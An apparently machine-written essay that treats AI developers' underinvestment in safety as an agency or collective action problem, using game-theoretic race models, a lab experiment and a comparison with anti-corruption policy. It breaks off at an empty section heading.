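# Monitoring, Bonding and Incentives When AI Safety Investment Is a Collective Action Problem

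## Agency problems and collective action problems

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) uses, and the delay it accepts, to lower the risk its systems pose. It includes testing a model before release and holding it back if the tests find a problem. The companies that build the most capable systems compete for customers, investors and staff, and each bears the burden of its own caution. Economics offers two accounts of why they might invest too little. In an agency problem, the people who make the decisions want something different from the people they act for, and nobody can watch them closely enough. In a collective action problem, every company would be better off if all of them took more care, but each has reason not to, or not to until it is sure the others will.

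Economists have well-developed remedies for agency problems: monitoring the agent, having the agent post a bond, and designing its rewards and penalties. It is much less obvious that these remedies would also work for collective action problems.

### Principals and agents

When a homeowner hires a roofer, the homeowner is the principal, the party that delegates a task, and the roofer is the agent, the party that carries it out with interests or information of its own. The homeowner wants a roof that lasts thirty years, while the roofer wants to collect his fee and start the next job soon. Once the tiles are on, the homeowner cannot see whether the roofer laid the membrane beneath them properly, and if the roof leaks four years later, the roofer can blame a storm. He is therefore tempted to take less care than he agreed to, which is known as moral hazard. It arises when the agent's effort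 is hidden or when someone else bears the costs of the agent's carelessness, and both are true here. Hidden information also causes trouble before any work begins, because the roofer has been up in the loft and knows whether the timbers need replacing, while the homeowner has to take his word for it.

In their classic paper *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people (the principals) engage another (the agent) to perform a service for them and give the agent some power to make decisions. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling divide the resulting cost into three parts.

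The principal bears the monitoring costs. The owner, for example, might pay a surveyor to inspect the membrane before the tiles go on. The agent bears the bonding costs, which he incurs to guarantee that he will not harm the principal, or that the principal will be compensated if he does. Our roofer might leave part of his fee with a third party for five years and forfeit it if the roof leaks. The residual loss is the money value of the gap that remains between what the agent does and what would have been best for the principal, after both sides have done all the monitoring and bonding that is worthwhile. Some loss can remain even when nobody has made a mistake, because preventing it can cost more than it saves. A surveyor on the scaffolding all day would catch more faults, but he might well cost more than the faults he caught.

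Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" broadly, to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. A narrower usage is more helpful for asking which tools work where. In this usage, monitoring is spending to observe what the agent does, an audit is monitoring by a designated examiner, and pay and penalties belong to incentive design. These categories still overlap. Jensen and Meckling set out to explain, among other things, why managers themselves hire independent auditors to vouch for their accounts. An agent whom nobody trusts gets worse terms, so he can benefit from paying for his own inspection. The audit then serves as both monitoring and a bond.

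### Public goods and free riders

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not contribute to a common goal, even when they would all gain if everyone contributed, unless somebody coerces them or offers each a separate reward for taking part. His conclusion holds even when the members agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. Many social scientists had assumed that a group with a common interest would act on it, much as a single person acts on his own.

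The reason is that they want a public good, which Olson defines as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group once any member has it. His example is a higher price in a competitive industry. Every firm wants it, but the industry can only get it by producing less, so each firm would like the others to cut back. A firm that cut back alone would sell less, and the price would still fall. Someone who enjoys such a good without contributing is a free rider.

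The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* says that a contribution can consist in giving up resources or in restraining oneself. Safety investment involves both, since a developer gives up staff and computing power when it tests a model and restrains itself when it delays a release. If a serious accident with one company's model would bring public anger and hasty legislation down on all developers, then a lower chance of such an accident is a public good for the group, and a company that contributed nothing to it still benefits. This does not hold for all safety spending. A model that makes fewer mistakes may sell better, and its maker keeps that gain, so the collective action problem concerns only the part of the benefit that the spender cannot keep.

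Olson was writing about large groups, so his argument may apply less well to the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI systems. He says that his conclusions do not fully apply to small groups, whose members may well contribute something voluntarily, though in most cases less than would be best for the group. An older example from David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also suggests that small groups cooperate more easily. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but a thousand neighbours cannot.

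But even a small group may fail to provide a collective good. The political theorist Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, follows Russell Hardin in holding that even in a group of two, it may not be worthwhile for either member to provide the good alone. Taylor thinks it is a mistake to dwell on whether others would notice a missing contribution, because even if they would, the contributor may still gain less from contributing than they give up.

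### The two-developer game

A simple game shows how two developers can end up in this position. Each either invests in safety or cuts it, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers represent what each company gets from the outcome, after all costs and risks to itself. They are only illustrative, and formal models of AI races are much more complex. The game has two versions, which differ in what a developer gets when it cuts safety while its rival invests.

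| Developer | Rival | Payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma version | Payoffs in the assurance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests | Invests | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Invests | Cuts | 1 and 8 | 1 and 5 |
| Cuts | Invests | 8 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| Cuts | Cuts | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

In the version where the lone cutter gets 8, a developer whose rival invests gets 6 by investing and 8 by cutting. If the rival cuts, the developer gets 1 by investing and 3 by cutting. Cutting is better by 2 either way. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both cut and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both invested.

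This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form as an ordering of four payoffs. The temptation to defect alone (here 8) exceeds the reward for joint cooperation (6), which exceeds the punishment for joint defection (3), which exceeds the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (1). In any game with this ordering, joint defection (here, joint cutting) is the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Taking turns at cutting would also be worse than joint investment, because a developer that alternated between 8 and 1 would average 4.5 instead of 6.

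Each developer needs to know only its own payoffs, because cutting safety investment gives it a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Secrecy therefore does not cause the failure. Even if each company could see everything in the other's laboratory, a developer that saw its rival investing would still cut, because it would get 8 instead of 6. An unenforced promise to invest would not help either. Taylor points out that, in such situations, each party to an agreement that nobody enforces has no more reason to keep it than it had to show restraint before making it.

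Suppose the lone cutter gets 5 instead of 8, perhaps because a risky product sells badly beside a careful one. If its rival invests, a developer gets 6 from investing and 5 from cutting, so investing is better. If its rival cuts, it gets 1 from investing and 3 from cutting, so cutting is better. There are now two stable outcomes, both investing and both cutting. Both developers prefer the first, and each will invest if it expects the other to.

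Economists call this an assurance game, after the "assurance problem" that Amartya Sen described in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). As Hammond (2008) restates it in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, cooperating is a player's best reply only if all the others cooperate, and without enough confidence in them, the best reply is to defect. Philosophers tend to illustrate it with a hunting story. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters lose sight of each other while pursuing a stag. Neither can kill it alone, though each could settle for a hare. Both prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter who waits for a partner who has gone after a hare gets nothing.

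Let *p* be the probability one developer assigns to its rival investing. Investing then yields 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, which is 1 + 5*p*. Cutting yields 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which is 3 + 2*p*. Investing yields more only when *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to invest will therefore cut, even though both would rather invest together. In the prisoner's dilemma version, investing yields 1 + 5*p* and cutting yields 3 + 5*p*, so cutting yields more whatever the value of *p*.

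Whether the assurance game counts as a collective action problem depends on the definition. Hammond describes its difficulty as one of coordination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes coordination problems, where people fail for lack of information, from collective action problems, where their interests conflict. A broader definition also covers people who hold back only because they are unsure what others will do. This definition suits AI developers better because outsiders cannot easily tell which game the companies are playing. For example, an executive who says "we would slow down if they did" may be truthfully describing an assurance game or bluffing in a prisoner's dilemma.

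Taylor argues that assurance games, and more often games of chicken, model important classes of public goods problems better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In chicken, each player would rather bear the burden alone than have nobody bear it. The payoffs above rule that out, since a company gets 1 if it invests alone and 3 if all cut, but a company convinced that a catastrophe was close might prefer to invest alone.

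### Where the two problems part

In an agency problem, the agent and the principal want different things, whereas in a collective action problem, equals work against one another although they want the same outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the developers agree only that both investing is better than both cutting. Each would most like to cut while the other invests, and so get 8, which is why they both end up cutting.

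If the owner could see every nail go in and could withhold payment, most of the roofer's moral hazard would disappear, but full visibility would not help the developers in the prisoner's dilemma. The owner also chose the roofer and can dismiss him, whereas neither developer hired the other or gave it any task. It is therefore unclear who would apply a remedy that needs a willing principal.

Jensen and Meckling distinguish agency problems from collective action problems less sharply. They say agency costs arise wherever two or more people cooperate, even with no clear principal, and give the writing of their own paper as an example. This is a fair point about shirking, which also happens among co-authors. But they define monitoring costs as spending by the principal, and neither of two rivals is the other's principal.

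### The chain of delegation

A company can face both problems at once. The diagram below runs from the public down to the AI models. Solid arrows show delegation, and dotted arrows show examination without delegation.

```
public --> government --> auditor ..> board --> managers --> staff --> models   (developer A)
                                  ..> board --> managers --> staff --> models   (developer B)
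```

The public delegates to its government, and Jensen and Meckling list governmental authorities among the places where agency problems arise. This top link in the chain of delegation also contains a collective action problem, because the principal is millions of people and keeping a government honest is a public good for them. A voter who spends an evening studying a minister's record gives up the whole evening but shares the benefit with everyone.

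The auditor is the government's agent if the government appoints it and receives its reports. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor is the developer's agent, at least by contract, and the solid arrow should start from the developer.

An auditor is not the board's principal, because it examines the company without asking the board to do anything on its behalf. The government is usually not a principal either. A developer builds models on its own account, and a law that requires it to take care limits its business without making it anyone's agent. A government that buys a system from the developer is a principal, like any other customer. People sometimes describe AI companies as agents of the public, which may be a reasonable way to express what the companies owe, but the public has no contract with them.

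The chain of delegation therefore breaks where it reaches the company. In an ordinary company the board answers to the owners, who want a return on their money and, as investors, care about safety only to the extent that an accident would cost them. Even if managers, staff and models did exactly what the owners wanted, both companies in the prisoner's dilemma version would still cut, and both sets of owners would still get 3.

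Inside an AI developer, the relationships are familiar agency relationships. Fama and Jensen (1983) propose that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the main financial risk control agency problems by having some people initiate and implement decisions and others ratify and monitor them. In an AI developer, managers would propose and carry out a release, and the board would approve and monitor it. Managers in turn delegate to staff. Jensen and Meckling expect agency costs at every level of an organisation, but find the lower levels harder to analyse because explicit contracts there specify rights and duties less fully.

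The last link, from staff to models, is an agency relation only by analogy. An engineer does delegate work to a model when she gives it a programming task and lets it decide the details. But Jensen and Meckling's definition applies to persons who make contracts, and a model neither signs a contract nor earns a fee that it could forfeit.

The diagram also corrects a simplification in the game, which treats each developer as a single chooser. Jensen and Meckling object to describing a firm this way. They call it a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among people with conflicting aims, and they compare its behaviour to that of a market. If the payoffs of 6 and 8 belong to the owners, a manager whose bonus depends on an early release may have a strong reason to cut even in the assurance version, where the owners would gladly invest alongside a careful rival.

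Neither kind of arrow connects developer A with developer B. Neither developer can instruct, inspect or dismiss the other without the other's consent. A common rule, meaning a requirement that binds every competing developer at once, has to come from a government with authority over both or from an arrangement they set up together.

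## Why competing developers may underinvest in safety

The payoffs in the two-developer game are invented, so the game cannot show that AI companies face a collective action problem. They may not, since carmakers and drug companies also compete hard and most of what they sell is reasonably safe.

### What normally makes safety pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name three pressures that lead companies to invest in safety. Customers pay more for products they believe to be safe, courts make companies compensate the people they harm, and regulators forbid or fine the worst practices. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most likely reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety.

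Buyers' choices, regulation and liability law may all do less to encourage safety in AI than in other industries. A buyer can't easily inspect a complex AI model, just as a passenger can't inspect the software that flies a plane. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor plan if the first serious accident is irreversible. Developers themselves may not know how risky a model is, and a regulator who can't measure the risk may be too strict or too lax. Many of the harms would also fall on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Liability law could make the company pay for these harms, but only up to what it owns, so the company has little reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse.

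With incentives this weak, even a monopolist would spend too little on safety, and competition makes the problem worse. If one company tests less in order to release sooner, it improves its competitive position at its rivals' expense, which gives them a reason to test less too. Once they have all done so, each has roughly the same competitive position as before but a more dangerous product.

Underinvestment in safety is a collective action problem for the companies only if they would themselves prefer the safer outcome, and Askell and colleagues believe many of them would. They use the broad definition, which covers both versions of the two-developer game as well as price wars. In a price war, customers benefit from the companies' failure to cooperate, and competition law exists partly to prevent such cooperation. Cooperation on safety is different because the public gains from it too, and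 companies that agreed on a level of testing could still compete on everything else.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to a number in the two-developer game, where *p* is the probability a developer assigns to its rival investing in safety.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the game |
|---|---|---|
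| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will cooperate | *p* rises |
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more | The 6 rises |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | The 1 rises |
| Low advantage | Taking advantage of a cooperator is worth less | The 8 (or 5) falls |
| Shared downside | Defecting together is worth less | The 3 falls |

How much these factors help depends on the version of the game. In the assurance version, a developer invests if *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose customers rewarded careful companies a little, so that a lone investor got 2 instead of 1. Investing would then yield 2 + 4*p* and cutting 3 + 2*p*, so the developer would invest if *p* were above one-half. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the developer would still cut after the same change, because cutting yields 3 + 5*p*, which is always more than 2 + 4*p*. More trust would not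 change that choice either. Joint investment becomes stable only if the lone cutter's payoff falls from 8 to below 6, or the payoff from joint investment rises from 6 to above 8. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but the reverse is not true.

The companies also compete repeatedly. A developer gains less from cutting safety investment this year if it expects its rival to retaliate next year, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can resemble an assurance game. Askell and colleagues therefore think one-shot games make the problem look harder than it is. But they add that very rapid progress would bring the race closer to a single round, since retaliation doesn't threaten a company that is already far ahead.

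### An early model of the race

Askell and colleagues draw on a formal model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

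Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all are equally careful, each has a one-in-*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises this chance by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* if the system works, so it is worth *se* on average. Against this, the team runs a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

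*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

The teams take every precaution if *µ* is at least *en*, the product of their enmity and their number. Below that threshold, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the level of safety. When *µ* is larger, skill matters more and skimping on safety helps less, so the teams have more reason to be careful. Since they all skimp equally, none gains an advantage. Each would have the same chance of winning if they all took every precaution, without the risk of disaster, so this is a collective action problem.

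Teams generally take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so it takes great risks when the runner-up is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is always the safest condition. However, this finding is about knowledge of capabilities, and a team might react quite differently to learning how careful its rivals are.

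If each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take risks with safety. When winning also depends heavily on capability, adding teams lowers the danger because a weak team is less likely to win.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

In that model, winning never leaves a team worse off than getting nothing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when winning can leave a team worse off. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous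 when it arrives.

Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so only if the number of competing firms is below a critical number. Above that number, doom is so likely that the expected value is negative, but the firms still race. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that withdraws gives up its chance of winning but would still be hit by a catastrophe that another firm caused. If every firm has more to spend, AGI always comes sooner, but the extra resources make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above.

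Dziuda's explanation matches the case in the two-developer game where the rival cuts. In both versions of the game, a developer then gets 3 by cutting and 1 by investing. Which version applies depends on what the developer would do if its rivals stopped cutting.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, models a race between two sides to build a superintelligent system. If neither builds one, both get zero. A side that builds one alone either wins or causes doom, so it will build only if the chance of winning times the value of the prize exceeds the chance of doom times the loss. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worthwhile only when the probability of doom is below 10 percent. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, or assurance game. *Against racing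 to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma model, arguing that people may overestimate what racing achieves and that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) seems to point the other way. It models the race as a decision about when to invest under uncertainty, and finds a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. A greater risk of catastrophe makes this region larger, because a firm would be doomed anyway if it came second and may as well gamble on coming first.

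These results conflict less than they seem to. When the risk of catastrophe is high, racing is unattractive to a developer whose rival has stopped, but a developer whose rival is still racing faces most of that risk whatever it does. The same risk can therefore lead all developers to hold back or leave them all racing, as in the assurance game.

### When profit-seeking firms slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when each outcome can occur. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which might represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate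 at which disasters occur, called the hazard, stays constant or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate *β*.

Firms that "pace" advance in step with the threshold. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two amounts of profit growth:

- If both firms race instead of pacing, the profits of each grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because its own extra progress helps it and its rival's hurts it. When the hazard is lower than this, only racing is an equilibrium.
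- A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival goes on racing. When the hazard is higher than this, even a lone firm gains by slowing down for a while, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is.
- Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

Since the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. In one of their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing, but the leader does not slow down, because slowing until a committed racer catches up would earn it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 from racing at once.

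The middle range is an assurance game. In the low range, the firms have no collective action problem, because both earn more when both race. The model includes only the firms' own lost profits, so a disaster that would be terrible for everyone else may barely affect their decision. Better coordination between the firms would not help the public in this range.

No range corresponds to the prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees its rival's speed at once and can respond before a firm that breaks away benefits from the payoff of 8. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a while. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader may keep racing even when the hazard is high, because it would lose too much by waiting for the threshold to catch up.

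### Separating the prize from the shared hazard

A developer may hurry because it wants to win, or because others will bear most of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each motive contributes. He calls the first the contest, in which a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. The second is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy what all of them have at stake, but each lab considers only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds.

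Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three labs race, each uses half its computing power for capabilities research, and the period lasts 18 months. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three at the level that maximizes their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months. The racing labs therefore finish more than four years sooner than they would if they chose their pace together. The joint payoff counts only the labs, not customers or the public.

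In the model, slowing down helps because safety knowledge accumulates over time. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Racing carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety would lower that only to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under coordination.

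To separate the two motives, Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard for a lab to accept it. At racing speed, the monthly hazards add up to about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. One more month of delay would lower this total by 0.083. Without the contest, a lab would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0075, because it discounts the future by 0.25 percent (0.0025) a month and counts only a third of the hazard, which triples the reduction it requires. The labs race nonetheless, so the contest has to account for the rest of their unwillingness to delay. Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. The contest's share is smaller if the hazard externality is removed first, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. When racing carries a 25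 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 percent if it is removed first and 44 percent on average.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements about a scenario. He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. Fitting the model to a very fast race is bound to make the contest look strong. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest leads the labs to choose half. The model is more useful for showing how the two motives work than for predicting how many months a common rule would add.

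If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because its work would move every lab forward. Labs would lose both motives to race and would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases would have a weaker effect because they come late and leave things out. Gan also finds that safety audits do not slow the race and that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule.

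### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also raise safety investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several firms that build products on it. The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies, but not catastrophes. In one example, competing travel agencies use chatbots that might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and an agency whose chatbot does so loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty.

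Safety training therefore cuts an agency's costs, as cheaper office space would. An agency with lower costs can expand and take business from the others. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. Like a price war, this collective action problem pushes them towards something customers want.

The provider, by contrast, may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it has to pay for that work before it negotiates its fees, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. The developers of the most advanced models are providers in Tsoy's sense, while the companies with the strongest reason to prevent everyday errors may be their customers.

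The results differ from those of the race models mainly because different people bear the harm. If a firm that cuts safety alone loses its own customers, its payoff falls while its careful rival's stays the same. A large enough loss lowers that payoff from 8 to below 6, the payoff when both firms are careful, and removes the prisoner's dilemma. If a catastrophe would end everyone's business, the careful rival suffers as much as the firm that caused it, and the careless firm has no such reason to hold back. A developer can therefore have good reason to stop its model from insulting people but much less reason to prevent a disaster.

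Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can also lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially if their systems rely on similar technology. But firms may instead wait too long, hoping to learn from their rivals' experiments. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and know more about the market. Firms in such an industry would have little reason to race. The case for expecting serious underinvestment in safety is therefore strongest where one firm's failure would harm all of them and the first to market keeps most of the gains.

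### How people behave in an artificial race

All of these models assume that developers calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a simple two-player race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. According to Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a Safe player earned 1.0 per round against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe player earned 2.4 and 2.0 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and players who were level shared it.

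Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything, including the earnings from each round. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people copied their opponents, with the odds of an Unsafe choice about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe (coefficients of 0.607 and 0.640 in the two fullest models).

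The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.296). This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, with a larger lead raising the odds of an Unsafe choice. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns would need to be tested in a new sample.

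How much of this applies to companies is uncertain. The players had no investors, customers or regulators. A player also earned 1.4 more in every round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the opponent did, so frequent Unsafe play need not reflect a fear of losing the race. More importantly, a setback hurt only the winner. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how people compete for a prize, but none about how they behave when their carelessness endangers everyone. AI systems cannot easily stand in for human players either. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and found no common strategy. Some could recite the rules but still lost track of the state of the race.

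The copying is still what we would expect in an assurance game, or in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where people punish an opponent for cutting corners. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

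## Whether monitoring helps when no one is placed to enforce

Suppose an inspector could enter both developers' laboratories and publish exactly how much each spends on safety. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, cutting would still pay each developer 2 more than investing, so somebody would have to act on the report. A sceptic can turn this observation into a general argument against using the economists' remedies on a race:

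1. Monitoring, bonding and incentive design need a principal who wants the agent to take care and can impose consequences when it does not.
2. Competing developers have no such principal, because the governments and boards that might fill the role also want to win.
3. A developer that cuts safety investment is making a reasoned response to its rivals. It is not secretly shirking.

The sceptic concludes that the remedies will fail.

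Economic theory lends some support to the claim that the remedies need a principal. Holmstrom (1979) traces moral hazard to actions that nobody can observe and therefore write into a contract. The natural remedy is to monitor the actions and use the results in the contract. In simple cases where monitoring is complete, a "forcing contract" that penalises the wrong actions can achieve the best possible result. But the monitoring would achieve little without the penalty, which somebody has to impose.

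The claim about governments and boards is based on what they stand to gain. A board answers to owners who would receive the 8, and a government may believe that its security or economy depends on having the leading developer. As for secrecy, developers sometimes say openly that they will be less cautious, as Anthropic did when it dropped an earlier pledge to pause in its published 2026 policy.

Even if this is true, the remedies fail only while nobody has both the power and the motive to enforce. The argument describes the developers' current situation and leaves open whether somebody could change it.

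### The same dispute about corruption

Political scientists have had much the same dispute about corruption. Most anti-corruption programmes rest on agency theory. Marquette and Peiffer (2018), in *Grappling with the “real politics” of systemic corruption*, explain that this approach identifies two agency problems: senior officials cannot fully watch their subordinates, and the public cannot fully watch its officials. The programmes therefore limit officials' discretion, monitor them more closely, support watchdog groups and increase penalties. Yet observers consider most of the worst-affected countries as corrupt as before.

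In *Why Anticorruption Reform Fails*, Persson, Rothstein and Teorell (2013) drew on interviews in Kenya and Uganda to conclude that corruption in thoroughly corrupt countries resembles a collective action problem. Reforms based on agency theory fail there because they rest on the assumption that some principals are incorruptible. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Failure of Anti-Corruption Policies* (2010), they add that most people disapprove of corruption and know the damage it does, but very few keep fighting it because in the short term they lose more than they gain. An official who refuses bribes while everyone else takes them is like the developer that invests alone and gets 1 instead of 3.

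Enforcers face the same choice as the people they monitor. Peiffer writes in Devpolicy's *Corruption and collective action* (2015) that those whose job is to monitor and punish corruption may feel that doing so will make little difference when everyone is corrupt.

Marquette and Peiffer reply that this criticism misreads agency theory, which assumes that principals have interests but not that they are honest. The theory predicts that a principal with no stake in honest government will not enforce it. They also argue that agency theory and collective action theory describe the same calculation. Someone deciding whether to take a bribe considers how likely he is to get away with it, whether he is an agent deceiving a principal or a free rider letting down a group. Better monitoring and stiffer penalties should therefore reduce corruption on either theory.

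They also complain that the critics use only a small part of collective action theory. The critics concentrate on trust, but one review of the field listed more than thirty factors that may affect whether a group cooperates, including its size, how often its members deal with one another and how easily they can monitor one another. The campaign group Transparency International, for example, promotes Integrity Pacts, in which a government and the companies bidding for a public contract agree in writing to refrain from bribery and collusion, and independent observers monitor the process. People often cite the pacts as a model of the collective action approach, but the pacts run into trouble when information is scarce, the parties cannot watch each other, or the government does not really want to take part.

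The two problems can also occur together in one office. Marquette and Peiffer describe a senior official who could stop his department from handing out jobs as favours. He may see no reason to, since other departments do the same and he may not hold his post for long. If he does want to stop it, he may still be unable to watch his recruiters closely enough. Better monitoring would help only if he wants to stop it.

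The evidence is inconclusive. Marquette and Peiffer cite a 2012 review which found that only reforms of public financial management, meaning how governments budget and account for money, clearly reduced corruption. The evidence for other measures in the agency tradition was weak or fair at best. These findings fit the critics' view, but they are not strong evidence that the other measures fail, and they cannot show whether the monitoring was useless or nobody acted on it. Interviews can show how people see their choices, but they are much less informative about what would happen if somebody enforced the rules.

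Uganda itself provides a partial counterexample. The bribery rate in the country's health sector halved between 2010 and 2015, according to Transparency International surveys. Researchers who investigated the decline pointed to a fairly new Health Monitoring Unit, which tried to make health workers afraid of being caught. One sector over five years is limited evidence, and the decline may have had other causes, but it suggests that somebody can sometimes enforce rules even where corruption is common.

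In their rejoinder, *Getting the basic nature of systemic corruption right*, Persson, Rothstein and Teorell (2019) argue that the tools of agency theory will not solve the collective action problem and that elites are the least likely people to carry out reform. Marquette and Peiffer had suggested that corruption persists partly because it solves problems for people, such as getting treatment at an understaffed clinic. The three reply that it may do so in the short term but is still a problem for society as a whole, and that talk of its uses could give corrupt elites an excuse to carry on. As an alternative, Rothstein's *Fighting Systemic Corruption* (2018) recommends policies that change the basic social contract instead of relying solely on measures that change the incentives of corrupt people.

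Marquette and Peiffer are right that agency theory does not require a willing principal. But this weakens the critics' case less than it seems, because explaining a reform's failure by the indifference of its principals does not produce a principal who cares. The critics show that principals who care are scarce in some countries, but not that monitoring would be useless to those who exist.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

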